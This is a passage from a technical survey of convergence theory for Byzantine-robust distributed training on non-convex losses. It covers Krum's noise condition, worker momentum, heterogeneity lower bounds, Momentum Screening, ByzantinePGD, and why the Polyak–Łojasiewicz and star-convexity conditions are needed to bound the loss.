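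1. $\langle \mathbb{E}[A],\, g\rangle \ge (1-\sin\varphi)\,\lVert g\rVert^2 > 0$.
2. For $r = 2, 3, 4$, the moment $\mathbb{E}\lVert A\rVert^r$ stays below a linear combination of products of the honest vectors' own moments.

A rule meets condition 1 if its average output lies within a distance $\lVert g\rVert \sin\varphi$ of $g$, because an error of that length can reduce the inner product by at most $\lVert g\rVert^2\sin\varphi$. With $\varphi = 30°$, for example, the average output can be wrong by half the length of the gradient, in any direction, and the average step still points downhill. Condition 2 excludes rare but very large outputs that could move the model far away. Léon Bottou's 1998 convergence proof for ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs these two properties, so it also applies to any rule that has them.

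Krum has them only if the honest gradients are not too noisy. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one honest vector, that is, its expected squared distance from $g$, the requirement is

$$C\sigma^2 < \lVert g\rVert^2, \qquad C = 2\left(m-f+\frac{f(m-f-2)+f^2(m-f-1)}{m-2f-2}\right).$$

Under this condition and some standard ones, such as those on the step sizes, the gradient converges to zero with probability one. El Mhamdi and colleagues say that gradient descent on a non-convex objective ends up in a region where the loss is flat or at a local minimum.

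The noise requirement becomes harder to meet as training approaches a stationary point, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise from random batches usually does not. If $\sigma$ stays constant, the requirement fails once the gradient norm has fallen to $\sqrt C\,\sigma$. After that, the proof no longer rules out the attacker turning the average step uphill.

### The noise condition in actual training

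In *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020), El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault later checked how often the requirement holds. They used 51 workers to train a small fully connected network on MNIST, and 25 workers to train a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Either about a quarter or nearly half of the workers were Byzantine. In one attack, the Byzantine workers sent the honest average shifted by 1.5 standard deviations in every coordinate. In the other, they sent the honest average multiplied by −0.1.

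The coordinate-wise median has a requirement of the same form, with $C = m - f$. The table shows the largest noise $\sigma$ that each requirement permits in these experiments, as a percentage of the true gradient's norm.

| Workers | Byzantine workers | Krum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 12 | 4.3% | 16% |
| 51 | 24 | 0.6% | 19% |
| 25 | 5 | 8.9% | 22% |
| 25 | 11 | 1.7% | 27% |

(The median's requirement becomes milder as the number of Byzantine workers rises, which must be an artefact of the proof.)

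El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that real gradients were far noisier than the requirements allow. In 394 of 400 attacked training runs, Krum's requirement failed at every step. In the other six, the requirements held for at most 4 of 3,000 steps. The variance was often ten to a hundred times too large, so batches would have had to be larger by the same factor. The settings were close to those of the papers that introduced the two attacks, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that the requirements probably failed in those papers' experiments too.

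Krum's theorem gives no guarantee when its condition fails, so these measurements do not refute it. But they mean that the theorem does not explain why Krum succeeds or fails in such experiments.

### Momentum at the workers

Averaging over time is a cheaper way to reduce noise than larger batches. With momentum, each update uses a sum of past gradients whose weights decay by a factor $\mu$ per step,

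$$G_t = \sum_{u=0}^{t} \mu^{t-u} g_u .$$

Usually the server computes this sum after aggregation. If the server averages the vectors, adding up the averages gives the same result as averaging the workers' sums. For a robust rule the order matters, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose that each worker compute its own sum and send that.

Suppose that the true gradient stays the same from step to step. The signal then adds up to $g/(1-\mu)$, whereas independent noise partly cancels and has variance $\sigma^2/(1-\mu^2)$. The ratio of variance to squared gradient norm therefore changes by the factor

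$$\frac{(1-\mu)^2}{1-\mu^2} = \frac{1-\mu}{1+\mu}.$$

This factor is 1/19 for $\mu = 0.9$, the value used on MNIST, and 1/199 for $\mu = 0.99$, the value used on CIFAR-10. In theory, such a reduction would close most of the measured gap.

In practice, the true gradient changes direction as the model moves, and past gradients that point in other directions cancel part of the signal. If the path bends sharply, as it tends to near a local minimum, momentum can make the ratio worse. El-Mhamdi and colleagues tracked how well successive gradients align. The alignment grew for about a dozen steps and then oscillated between helpful and harmful. A smaller step size improves the alignment because the gradient changes less from one step to the next.

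Accuracy still rose in almost every setting, by between 5 and 50 percentage points, with the largest gain for the median on CIFAR-10. The exception was Krum against the reversed average when nearly half the workers were Byzantine. Half of the 400 attacked runs already used momentum at the workers, so these gains occurred even though the theorem's condition still failed nearly everywhere. Reducing the noise makes attacks harder to disguise, even when the noise remains too high for the proof to apply.

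### The descent argument

Yin and colleagues do not require noise to be small relative to the gradient. Their Theorems 3 and 6 use the bound $\Delta$ on the aggregation error from the convex case to determine how much progress gradient descent can make when its gradients are wrong by up to $\Delta$. The argument is short, and most later results rely on variants of it.

Let $\hat g$ be the output of the aggregation rule in round $t$. Smoothness implies that the loss cannot exceed a parabola around the current point,

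$$F(w') \le F(w) + \langle \nabla F(w),\, w'-w\rangle + \tfrac L2 \lVert w'-w\rVert^2 .$$

Inserting the step $w_{t+1} = w_t - \hat g/L$ gives

$$F(w_{t+1}) \le F(w_t) - \frac1L\langle \nabla F(w_t), \hat g\rangle + \frac{1}{2L}\lVert \hat g\rVert^2
= F(w_t) - \frac{\lVert\nabla F(w_t)\rVert^2}{2L} + \frac{\lVert \hat g - \nabla F(w_t)\rVert^2}{2L}.$$

Multiplying out the last square gives the equality, and that square is at most $\Delta^2$. So in each round, the true gradient lowers the bound on the loss by $\lVert\nabla F(w_t)\rVert^2/2L$, and the attacker can raise it by at most $\Delta^2/2L$.

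As long as the gradient norm is above $\sqrt2\,\Delta$, the loss falls by more than $\Delta^2/2L$ per round. It cannot fall below its minimum $F^*$, so this can't go on for more than

$$T = \frac{2L\,(F(w_0)-F^*)}{\Delta^2}$$

rounds. At least one of the models up to that point must satisfy

$$\min_{0\le t\le T}\lVert\nabla F(w_t)\rVert \le \sqrt2\,\Delta .$$

This is Theorem 3, for the coordinate-wise median. Theorem 6 is the same statement for the trimmed mean, with $\Delta'$ in place of $\Delta$. The gradient norm therefore has the same rates as in the convex theorems.

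Both theorems also need a parameter space large enough to contain the model's steps. If $M$ bounds the gradient norm, each step has length at most $(M+\Delta)/L$, so $T$ steps cover at most $2(M+\Delta)(F(w_0)-F^*)/\Delta^2$. Yin and colleagues assume that the parameter space contains a ball of this radius around the starting point $w_0$.

The minimum $F^*$ affects only the number of rounds. The proof uses it to limit how far the loss can fall, and any other lower bound would work, such as zero for a loss that is never negative. If a classifier with ten classes has a loss of about 2.3 before training, with $L = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, then some model has a gradient norm of at most 0.014 after at most 46,000 rounds. The theorem holds whether that model's loss is 0.1 or 2.2.

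The proof gives only a little information about the loss. Before the first model with a small gradient appears, the loss falls in every round, so that model's loss is no higher than the untrained model's. Afterwards the attacker may be able to push the loss up again. Adding up the largest possible increases over all $T$ rounds gives $F(w_T) - F^* \le 2\,(F(w_0)-F^*)$, so the final model's excess loss is at most twice what it was before training.

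The gradient bound is also uninformative at the size of the MNIST example. Condition (2) of Theorem 3 fails, as before, and Theorem 6 guarantees only that the gradient norm is at most $\sqrt2\,\Delta'$. This bound is at least 1,550, while the true gradient norm never exceeds 40, so the untrained model already satisfies it. The prescribed number of rounds is also less than one.

### Noise can vanish, heterogeneity cannot

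Instead of asking when the first small gradient must appear, one can add up the descent inequality over $T$ rounds and divide:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\nabla F(w_t)\rVert^2 \le \frac{2L\,(F(w_0)-F^*)}{T} + \text{average squared aggregation error}.$$

The first term on the right goes to zero over time, so the aggregation error determines how small the gradient becomes. For an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, this error is bounded in terms of the spread of the honest vectors, which comes from random batches and heterogeneity.

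If all workers draw fresh examples from the same distribution, an algorithm can remove the effect of batch noise. Dorfman and colleagues explain that Byzantine workers who hide within noise of size $\sigma$ can shift the result by about $\sigma\sqrt\alpha$ in every round. Large batches would reduce the noise, but each worker would need on the order of $T$ examples in each of $T$ rounds. Momentum at the workers achieves the same reduction with fewer examples if the weight of the newest gradient is about $1/\sqrt T$.

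Dorfman and colleagues propose another method, which uses large batches only occasionally. In each round the server draws a number $J$, which takes the value $j$ with probability $2^{-j}$. Each worker computes gradients on batches of 1, $2^{J-1}$ and $2^J$ examples. The server aggregates each size separately into $A_0$, $A_{J-1}$ and $A_J$, where $A_j$ belongs to batches of $2^j$ examples, and takes its step with

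$$A_0 + 2^J\,(A_J - A_{J-1}).$$

If $2^J$ is larger than $T$, the method uses $A_0$ alone. On average, the factor $2^J$ cancels the probability $2^{-J}$. All the intermediate terms then cancel too, so the expected result is the same as with batches of about $T$ examples, but the expected number of examples per round grows only like $\log T$.

The average squared gradient norm then falls to zero like $\sqrt{\log T/T}$. This is slow, since halving the gradient norm takes about sixteen times as many rounds. A refined version still works if the set of Byzantine workers changes during training, as long as it changes in at most about $\sqrt T$ rounds. The limit of zero does not contradict the theorems of Yin and colleagues, because the supply of data here is unlimited, while their workers have only $n$ data points each and reuse them in every round.

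More examples do not help against heterogeneity. With exact gradients, we can insert Gaucher and colleagues' bound on the aggregation error, with its two measures of heterogeneity $G$ and $B$, into the averaged inequality for the honest workers' loss. The resulting bound on the average squared gradient norm approaches

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

when $\kappa B^2 < 1$.

A small example shows why no algorithm can remove this floor. Suppose the model has one parameter $w$ and there are ten workers, of whom up to two may be Byzantine. Eight workers report the gradient $w$ and two report $w - 1$. The two may be Byzantine, in which case the honest workers' average gradient is $w$. Or they may be honest workers with unusual data, and two of the other eight are Byzantine, in which case the honest average is $(6w + 2(w-1))/8 = w - 0.25$. The server receives the same messages in both cases,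 so it has to return the same model. The larger of the two possible gradient norms is smallest at $w = 0.125$, where both are 0.125.

For a general Byzantine fraction $\alpha$, the same construction leaves a squared gradient norm of at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{4(1-2\alpha)}\,\zeta_{\text{mean}}^2,$$

where $\zeta_{\text{mean}}^2$ is the mean squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and their average, so it plays the role of $G^2$ when $B = 0$. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved a lower bound of this order, $\alpha\zeta_{\text{mean}}^2$, for every algorithm. Since the smallest possible $\kappa$ is $\alpha/(1-2\alpha)$, an ideal aggregation rule would come within a factor of four of the bound in the example. The losses in the example are quadratic and hence convex, so the floor is not peculiar to non-convex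 objectives.

### Momentum Screening

The order of the floor depends on how one measures heterogeneity. Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, replace the mean by the maximum. They assume that no honest worker's gradient is ever further than $\zeta_{\max}$ from the honest average, and they obtain a floor of order $\alpha^2\zeta_{\max}^2$ for the squared gradient norm. (They write $\delta$ for the Byzantine fraction.)

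In their algorithm, Momentum Screening, each worker sends its momentum. The server accepts a vector if at least half of all the vectors, including the vector itself, lie within a radius $\tau$ of it, and averages the accepted ones. The bound on the aggregation error takes three steps:

1. If $\tau$ is at least the largest distance between two honest vectors, every honest vector passes, because honest workers are the majority.
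2. A Byzantine vector that passes has half of all vectors within $\tau$. At least one of these is honest, so the Byzantine vector is within $2\tau$ of every honest vector, and therefore of their average.
3. Byzantine vectors make up at most a share $\alpha$ of the accepted ones, so they shift the average by at most $2\alpha\tau$, and the squared error is at most $4\alpha^2\tau^2$.

Momentum reduces the part of $\tau$ needed to account for batch noise, leaving a part of order $\zeta_{\max}$. The server does not need to know the number of Byzantine workers, but the radius in the theorem depends on $\zeta_{\max}$ and the noise. In their experiments, Murata and colleagues chose the radius separately for each model and dataset.

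They also proved that no algorithm can achieve a better order than $\alpha^2\zeta_{\max}^2$ under their assumption. The example with ten workers illustrates this too, since $\zeta_{\max}$ is 0.75 there and the remaining squared gradient norm equals $\alpha^2\zeta_{\max}^2/4(1-2\alpha)^2$. The two lower bounds are compatible because limiting the largest deviation excludes some cases that a limit on the mean allows.

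Up to constants, the new floor is lower when $\alpha \le (\zeta_{\text{mean}}/\zeta_{\max})^2$. Murata and colleagues measured values of $\zeta_{\max}/\zeta_{\text{mean}}$ between about 1 and 3 for several neural networks. At a ratio of 3, the new floor is lower only if the Byzantine fraction is below one in nine. If nineteen of twenty honest workers agree and the other has very different data, the squared ratio is 19, and the advantage disappears once more than about one worker in nineteen is Byzantine.

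They tested the algorithm with 20 workers, three of them Byzantine. Half of the honest workers' data was a random sample, and the other half was sorted by class. For each rule, the table gives the best test accuracy reached during training, averaged over five trials, under the most damaging of five attacks. Centred clipping, one of the competitors, limits how far each worker's vector can pull the result away from the previous one. Before applying Krum and the two medians, the server averaged the workers' vectors in random groups of two, a step called bucketing.

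| Rule | Fully connected network, MNIST | VGG11 (a deep convolutional network), CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 89.3% | 19.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 88.2% | 19.1% |
| Krum | 92.8% | 40.6% |
| Geometric median | 90.2% | 20.3% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 22.7% |
| Momentum Screening | 94.5% | 82.8% |

According to Murata and colleagues, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi had proved that the four robust competitors reach the optimal order $\alpha\zeta_{\text{mean}}^2$. On the deep network, three of them were hardly better than the plain average, whereas Momentum Screening stayed above 80 per cent accuracy. We cannot tell from the accuracies alone whether the gradients had become small in these runs. The theory of centred clipping also assumes a Byzantine fraction of at most 0.1, and here it was 0.15. Still, an optimal order for the gradient norm evidently predicted poorly which rule would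 produce an accurate network.

### Which model has the small gradient

Training produces one model per round, and most of these theorems guarantee a small gradient for only some of those models. Krum's theorem is an exception because it shows that the whole sequence of gradients converges, so every sufficiently late model has a small gradient, but it requires a noise condition that, as we saw, almost never holds.

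Yin and colleagues bound the gradient norm of the best model. The server cannot identify that model because it does not have the true gradient, but in this setting it could find a suitable one using the aggregated gradient, which is off by at most $\Delta$. At the best model, the aggregated gradient has norm at most $(\sqrt2+1)\Delta$. If the server keeps the model with the smallest aggregated gradient, the true gradient there has norm at most $(\sqrt2+2)\Delta$, or about $3.4\,\Delta$.

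A bound on the average squared gradient norm over all rounds also bounds the expected squared gradient norm of a model drawn at random from the run, since the two are equal. Momentum Screening, as Murata and colleagues define it, returns such a random model. The bound does not guarantee a small gradient for any particular model. If the average squared gradient norm over 10,000 rounds is 0.01, the last model's could in principle be as high as 100.

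The Robust Average Gradient Algorithm (RAGA) shows how much this depends on convexity. In Zuo, Yan and colleagues' *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning With Adaptivity to Data Heterogeneity* (2024), each worker takes several local steps and sends the average of its gradients. The server combines these by a geometric median in which workers with more data count for more. Let $q$ be the honest workers' share of all data, $\theta$ a bound on the squared distance between a worker's gradient and the global one, and $\epsilon$ the tolerance with which the server computes the median. For non-convex losses and suitable step sizes, an average of the squared gradient norms, weighted by step size, approaches a level of at most

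$$\frac{16q^2\theta + 8q^2\sigma^2 + 2\epsilon^2}{(2q-1)^2}.$$

The best model's squared gradient norm is also below this level, because a minimum cannot exceed an average. The constants are large. If the server computes the median exactly, the level is about $28\,\theta + 14\,\sigma^2$ when Byzantine workers hold 20 per cent of the data, and $144\,\theta + 72\,\sigma^2$ when they hold 40 per cent. Zuo and colleagues also assume that no worker's gradient norm exceeds some constant, so at 40 per cent the bound improves on that assumption only if the honest gradients deviate from the global one by less than a twelfth of the constant. The batch noise $\sigma^2$ remains in the bound because RAGA uses no momentum.

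For strongly convex losses, a theorem for the same algorithm instead bounds the excess loss $F(w_T) - F^*$ of the last model, and this bound also vanishes with $\theta$, $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$. The aggregation error is the same in both theorems, so the difference comes from strong convexity.

Zuo and colleagues tested RAGA with 50 workers against Byzantine workers that sent Gaussian noise, which is a weak attack. With 40 per cent of the data under Byzantine control, LeNet, a small convolutional network, reached 77.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.3 per cent without an attack. Ordinary averaging fell to 10 per cent. They also present a fully connected network as their strongly convex case, which is a mistake if the network has a hidden layer, as a multilayer perceptron does. Swapping two hidden units gives different parameters with the same loss, but a strongly convex function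 has only one minimum.

A more recent theorem is explicit about the last model. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, study Muon, an optimizer for large neural networks. It replaces the momentum matrix of each layer by the nearest matrix whose singular values all equal one. In the Byzantine-robust version the workers send their momentum, and the server aggregates it robustly before making this replacement. The theorem measures gradients in the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. It assumes that the honest workers' gradients deviate from the global gradient by at most $B\lVert\nabla F(w)\rVert_* + \zeta$ on average. The average gradient norm over the run then has a bound that includes the term

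$$\frac{4c\alpha\,\zeta}{1-4c\alpha B},$$

where $c$ describes the quality of the aggregation rule. No choice of step size or momentum removes it. Nor can one count on a small Byzantine fraction to do so, because in the worst case the product $c\alpha$ is at least 1/2 for this way of measuring the error. The term is then at least $2\zeta$, and the theorem requires $B < 1/2$.

The algorithm returns the final model, but the guarantee holds for a model drawn uniformly at random from those produced during the run. Malinovsky and colleagues state that they do not claim it for the final one. A plausible reason is that Muon's steps have a fixed length however small the gradient is, so with a constant step size the model keeps moving. The paper does bound the final model's excess loss for star-convex objectives, a class somewhat wider than the convex ones.

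In their main experiments, 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds. All the variants used the same momentum and geometric median with bucketing, but differed in how the server turned the aggregate into a step. When the Byzantine workers imitated an honest one, accuracy was 29.7 per cent with ordinary gradient steps, 44.3 per cent when the server scaled the aggregate to a fixed Euclidean length, and 84.3 per cent with Muon. The theorem covers both the fixed-length variant and Muon, except for the approximation that Muon uses in practice. Without any attack, the fixed-length variant reached 49.0 per cent and Muon 88.0 per cent, so most of the difference between them is unrelated to robustness.

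These accuracies are for the model that did best on validation data, not the final model or a randomly chosen one. Choosing a model this way is sensible if the server has trustworthy validation data, but the theorem does not cover it.

In a separate test, the attacker could try four candidate messages on the geometric median before choosing one. Muon's accuracy fell from 88.1 to 36.5 per cent with the geometric median, and from 88.7 to 10.0 per cent with the average. Robust aggregation helped, but the network trained with it still misclassified nearly two thirds of the test images.

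## Why a small gradient does not bound the loss

A small gradient implies a small excess loss when the objective is convex. For a non-convex objective, it may not bound the excess loss at all, even if the attacker is active for only a few rounds and the gradient then goes to zero as the theorems guarantee. A function of a single parameter is enough to show this.

### Three wrong steps

Let $F(w) = (w^2-1)^2 + 0.3w$. Its derivative, $F'(w) = 4w^3 - 4w + 0.3$, is zero at three points.

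| $w$ | $F(w)$ | Kind of stationary point |
|---|---|---|
| −1.036 | −0.305 | Global minimum |
| 0.075 | 1.011 | Maximum, the barrier between the minima |
| 0.960 | 0.294 | Worse local minimum |

Training starts at $w = 0.05$ with step size 0.1. The gradient there is 0.10, so honest gradient descent moves left, slowly at first, and comes within 0.001 of the global minimum after 15 rounds.

Now suppose that in the first three rounds Byzantine workers make the aggregate too low by 0.2.

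| Round | True gradient | Aggregate | $w$ after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.06 | −0.14 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.093 |

The model has now crossed the barrier, and the attacker can stop. The true gradient is negative from here on, so honest steps move the model to the right. After 21 rounds in total, it is within 0.001 of the worse minimum. The gradient is zero there, but the excess loss is 0.294 + 0.305 = 0.60.

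Neither run violates a convergence guarantee. Both stay in a region where $F$ is smooth with $L = 10$, so the step size is $1/L$ and the averaged descent inequality applies. It bounds the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds by $26.3/T$ for the honest run and $26.4/T$ for the attacked one. The attack raises this bound by less than half a per cent, but it raises the final loss by 0.60.

A robust rule can also allow an error of 0.2. With one Byzantine worker in five, $\kappa$ is at least 1/3, so an error this large is possible once the honest gradients have a standard deviation of about 0.35.

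If the objective were strongly convex with $\lambda = 1$, the attacker could maintain a gradient error of 0.2 forever and the excess loss would still settle at or below $0.2^2/2 = 0.02$. Even in the example, where the attacker introduces the error matters more than how long it lasts. A permanent error of −0.2 near the global minimum would move the model from −1.036 to −1.012 and raise the loss by 0.002.

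The example shows only that such a failure is possible. An error of 0.2 can push the model over the barrier only from starting points between 0.025 and 0.075, where the opposing gradient is weak enough. If the starting point were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the attack would change the outcome from the better minimum to the worse one in 2.5 per cent of cases, while 46 per cent of honest runs would end in the worse minimum. These figures cannot be used to estimate the rates for neural networks, which have millions of parameters and differently shaped losses.

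### Saddle points that look like minima

In neural-network training, many stationary points are saddle points, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others, so the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) has a negative eigenvalue. Gradient descent with exact gradients almost never stays at such a point because any small displacement in a downward direction grows. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin et al., 2019) shows how Byzantine workers can prevent this escape.

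Suppose that near the origin

$$F(w) = \tfrac12 w_1^2 - \tfrac{\gamma}{2} w_2^2 .$$

Without an attack, each step multiplies $w_2$ by $1+\eta\gamma$, so the model soon leaves the saddle point. But the gradient in that direction is only $-\gamma w_2$, so an attacker who can shift the aggregate by $\Delta$ can cancel it as long as $|w_2| \le \Delta/\gamma$. Then $w_1$ shrinks to zero, $w_2$ stays where it is, and the aggregate approaches zero, as it would at a true minimum.

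An obvious remedy is to move the model to a random point within a radius $r$. With exact gradients, a tiny push suffices. Against this attack, the model still fails to leave the disc of radius $r$ with probability

$$\frac2\pi\left(\arcsin x + x\sqrt{1-x^2}\right), \qquad x = \frac{\Delta}{\gamma r},$$

if $x < 1$, and with certainty otherwise. The probability is 61 per cent if $r$ is twice $\Delta/\gamma$ and 13 per cent if it is ten times as large.

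Reducing the aggregation error $\Delta$ shrinks the region where an attacker can freeze the model, but it does not reduce the loss of a model frozen there. For example, $F(w) = (w^2-1)^2/4$ has a local maximum at zero and minima at $\pm1$, and the attacker can freeze any model within $\Delta$ of zero. For every $\Delta$ up to 1/2, the frozen model's excess loss is at least 9/64, or about 0.14. As $\Delta$ shrinks, a random start is less likely to fall in this region, but the excess loss of a model frozen there rises towards 0.25. In the convex case, the excess loss would shrink with $\Delta$.

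### ByzantinePGD

Yin and colleagues propose Byzantine Perturbed Gradient Descent, or ByzantinePGD, to escape these traps:

1. The server runs gradient descent with a robust aggregation rule until the aggregate has norm at most $3\Delta$. It stores the model at this point.
2. It moves the stored model to a random point within a radius $r$ and continues for a fixed number of rounds.
3. If the model travels at least a distance $R$ from that random point, the server concludes that it has escaped a saddle and resumes step 1 from the new position.
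4. If $Q$ such attempts all fail, the server returns the stored model.

The test in step 3 uses distance because the server has exact access to its own parameters. A test based on the loss would need reports from the workers, some of which send false reports. The attacker must also be unable to predict the server's random numbers, so this adversary is weaker than the one that knows them all.

The proof depends on the shape of the region of starting points from which an attacker can keep the model stuck. If the Hessian has a sufficiently negative eigenvalue, two points separated by more than a small distance along the corresponding eigenvector cannot both lie in this region. The region is therefore thin in that direction, and a large enough random perturbation lands outside it with probability at least one half. Repeating the attempt independently reduces the probability of failure geometrically.

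With $\rho$ limiting how quickly the Hessian changes, the returned model satisfies, with high probability,

$$\lVert\nabla F(w)\rVert \le 4\Delta, \qquad
\lambda_{\min}(\nabla^2F(w)) \ge -1900\,(\sqrt\rho + L)\,\Delta^{2/5} d^{1/5}\log\frac{10}{\Delta}.$$

This is a second-order guarantee, meaning that the gradient is small and no direction curves steeply downward. Its dependence on $\Delta$ may not be the best possible. The paper proves that no algorithm that uses only gradients of this accuracy can guarantee a smallest eigenvalue above $-\sqrt\Delta/2$, which leaves a gap between the powers 2/5 and 1/2 of $\Delta$.

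The constants matter more in practice. For the MNIST model with 7,850 parameters, $L = \rho = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, the right-hand side is about −25,000, but smoothness with $L = 1$ already implies that no eigenvalue is below −1. Even with one parameter, $\Delta$ would have to be around $10^{-13}$ before the theorem gave a tighter bound than smoothness does. Yin and colleagues state that they did not try to optimize the constants, so the result is best read as describing how the bound scales.

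Better constants would not rule out bad local minima. At $w = 0.960$ in the two-minimum example, the gradient is zero and the second derivative is 7.1, so the point meets both conditions exactly. A random push would have to move the model 0.885 to the left, past the barrier, to escape this minimum, and a push sized to escape the neighbourhood of a saddle need not be that large. SafeguardSGD, a later defence with a second-order guarantee, has the same limit. Such a guarantee comes close to an error bound only if all local minima of the objective are about equally good.

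### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

The two-minimum example goes wrong because the slope can be zero where the loss is high. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality forbids exactly this. For some $\mu > 0$ and all $w$,

$$\tfrac12\lVert\nabla F(w)\rVert^2 \ge \mu\,\big(F(w) - F^*\big).$$

Dividing by $\mu$ gives the same bound on the excess loss as strong convexity, with $\mu$ in place of $\lambda$. The condition dates from 1963. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt revived it in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (2016) and showed that it is weaker than the main alternatives then in use. Under PL, gradient descent reduces the excess loss by at least a fixed factor in every round. Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani proved in *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization* (2022) that PL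 is also necessary for this rate on smooth non-convex problems.

Inserting PL into the descent inequality for an aggregation error of at most $\Delta$ gives

$$F(w_{t+1}) - F^* \le \Big(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\Big)\big(F(w_t)-F^*\big) + \frac{\Delta^2}{2L}.$$

When the excess loss is above $\Delta^2/2\mu$, the gradient is longer than $\Delta$, so the attacker cannot cancel it. The excess loss therefore falls to $\Delta^2/2\mu$ or below, however the attacker varies the error from round to round. Unlike most of the non-convex theorems, this result bounds the loss, and the bound applies to the last model.

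PL rules out every stationary point that is not a global minimum. The two-minimum function violates it for any $\mu$, because at 0.960 the left-hand side of the inequality is zero and the right-hand side is $0.60\,\mu$. PL does allow some non-convexity. The function $w^2 + 3\sin^2 w$ is non-convex, but its only minimum is the global one, and it satisfies PL with $\mu$ of about 0.175. For this function, an aggregation error of 0.2 leaves the loss at most 0.11 above its minimum. PL also permits a curved valley of global minima, which *Fit without fear* (2021) gives as a reason to prefer it to convexity for networks with more parameters than data.

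It is hard to establish whether a given network satisfies the PL inequality. In their retrospective *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) concede that they know of no simple test. They also point out that the sum of two PL functions need not be PL. In distributed training, the objective is an average over the honest workers, so it might not satisfy the inequality even if every worker's own loss did.

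Most of the direct evidence is against PL. For shallow ReLU networks with slightly more units than necessary, *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) proves that PL fails even in a small neighbourhood of any global minimum where the loss is differentiable. In *Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization* (2024), Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues trained a classifier on a half-space problem without any attacker, and the gradient norm reached zero while the loss was still large.

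They also trained a three-layer LSTM, a recurrent network for text, on two language datasets. Using the last model as a stand-in for the minimum, they estimated that PL could hold along the training path only with $\mu$ between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$. With $\Delta = 0.01$, the bound $\Delta^2/2\mu$ would then be between 500 and 5,000. A language model that guesses uniformly among 10,000 words has a loss of only 9.2. So a network can satisfy PL and still have no useful error bound.

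### Star-convexity

A convex function lies on or below the straight line between any two points of its graph. A star-convex function only has to do so for lines that end at one global minimum $w^*$. For all $w$ and all $\beta$ between 0 and 1,

$$F(\beta w^* + (1-\beta)w) \le \beta F(w^*) + (1-\beta)F(w).$$

Letting $\beta$ go to zero turns this into

$$F(w) - F(w^*) \le \langle\nabla F(w),\, w-w^*\rangle \le \lVert\nabla F(w)\rVert\cdot\lVert w-w^*\rVert ,$$

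which is the bound for plain convex functions. An example is $|w|(1-e^{-|w|})$, which bends downward beyond $|w| = 2$ but rises steadily away from zero. As in the convex case, a proof still has to limit the distance to $w^*$. The star-convex theorem of Malinovsky and colleagues for Byzantine-robust Muon does this with weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little in every round and so keeps them in a bounded region.

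Like PL, star-convexity excludes bad local minima and saddles, because the excess loss must be zero wherever the gradient is zero. It also excludes most neural networks. If $w'$ is a second global minimum, then by definition every point between $w'$ and $w^*$ must be a global minimum too. Swapping two hidden units of the network at $w^*$ gives such a $w'$. At the midpoint, both units have the same weights and could be merged into one. So the loss can be star-convex only if a network with one unit fewer fits the data equally well.

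A weaker claim concerns only the models that training passes through. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2019) report in *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path* that, in various experiments, stochastic gradient descent follows a star-convex path when the training loss reaches approximately zero. By contrast, in the LSTM experiments of Islamov and colleagues, the inner product between the gradient and the direction from the final model to the current one was negative early in training, so downhill steps led away from where training eventually ended. Both findings can be right, since the networks and tasks differ, but neither comes from training under attack. Byzantine workers influence the path, so good behaviour along the honest path is little evidence about where they might push the model.

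Islamov and colleagues propose a condition that tolerates saddles and local minima. Let $f_i$ be the loss on example $i$, $f_i^*$ its own minimum, and $w_p$ the global minimum of $F$ nearest to $w$. They require, for some $a > b > 0$ and every $i$,

$$\langle\nabla f_i(w),\, w-w_p\rangle \ge a\big(f_i(w)-f_i(w_p)\big) - b\big(f_i(w)-f_i^*\big).$$

Averaging over the examples and setting the gradient to zero shows what remains of the error bound. At any stationary point,

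$$F(w) - F^* \le \frac{b}{a-b}\,\Big(F^* - \frac1N\sum_i f_i^*\Big).$$

The term in brackets measures how much worse the best single model fits the examples than models trained separately for each one. A loss that satisfies the condition can have local minima, but they cannot be arbitrarily bad. The condition provably holds for a two-layer ReLU network with a regularized logistic loss on any bounded set of parameters, with $a - b = 1$. However, the proof shows only that a suitable $a$ exists, and a large $a$ makes the bound weak. The paper's convergence theorems cover ordinary optimizers, not Byzantine-robust ones.

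### Very wide networks

Over-parameterized networks have more parameters than training examples and can usually fit all of them perfectly. For the squared loss one can see why this helps. Let $p(w)$ be the vector of the network's predictions on $N$ examples, $y$ the correct answers, $J$ the matrix of derivatives of $p$ with respect to the parameters, and $F(w) = \frac12\lVert p(w)-y\rVert^2$. The gradient is $J^\top(p-y)$, so

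$$\tfrac12\lVert\nabla F(w)\rVert^2 = \tfrac12 (p-y)^\top JJ^\top (p-y) \ge \lambda_{\min}(JJ^\top)\,F(w).$$

This is the PL inequality with $F^* = 0$ and $\mu$ equal to the smallest eigenvalue of the $N \times N$ matrix $JJ^\top$, the tangent kernel. That eigenvalue can be positive only if the model has at least as many parameters as examples.

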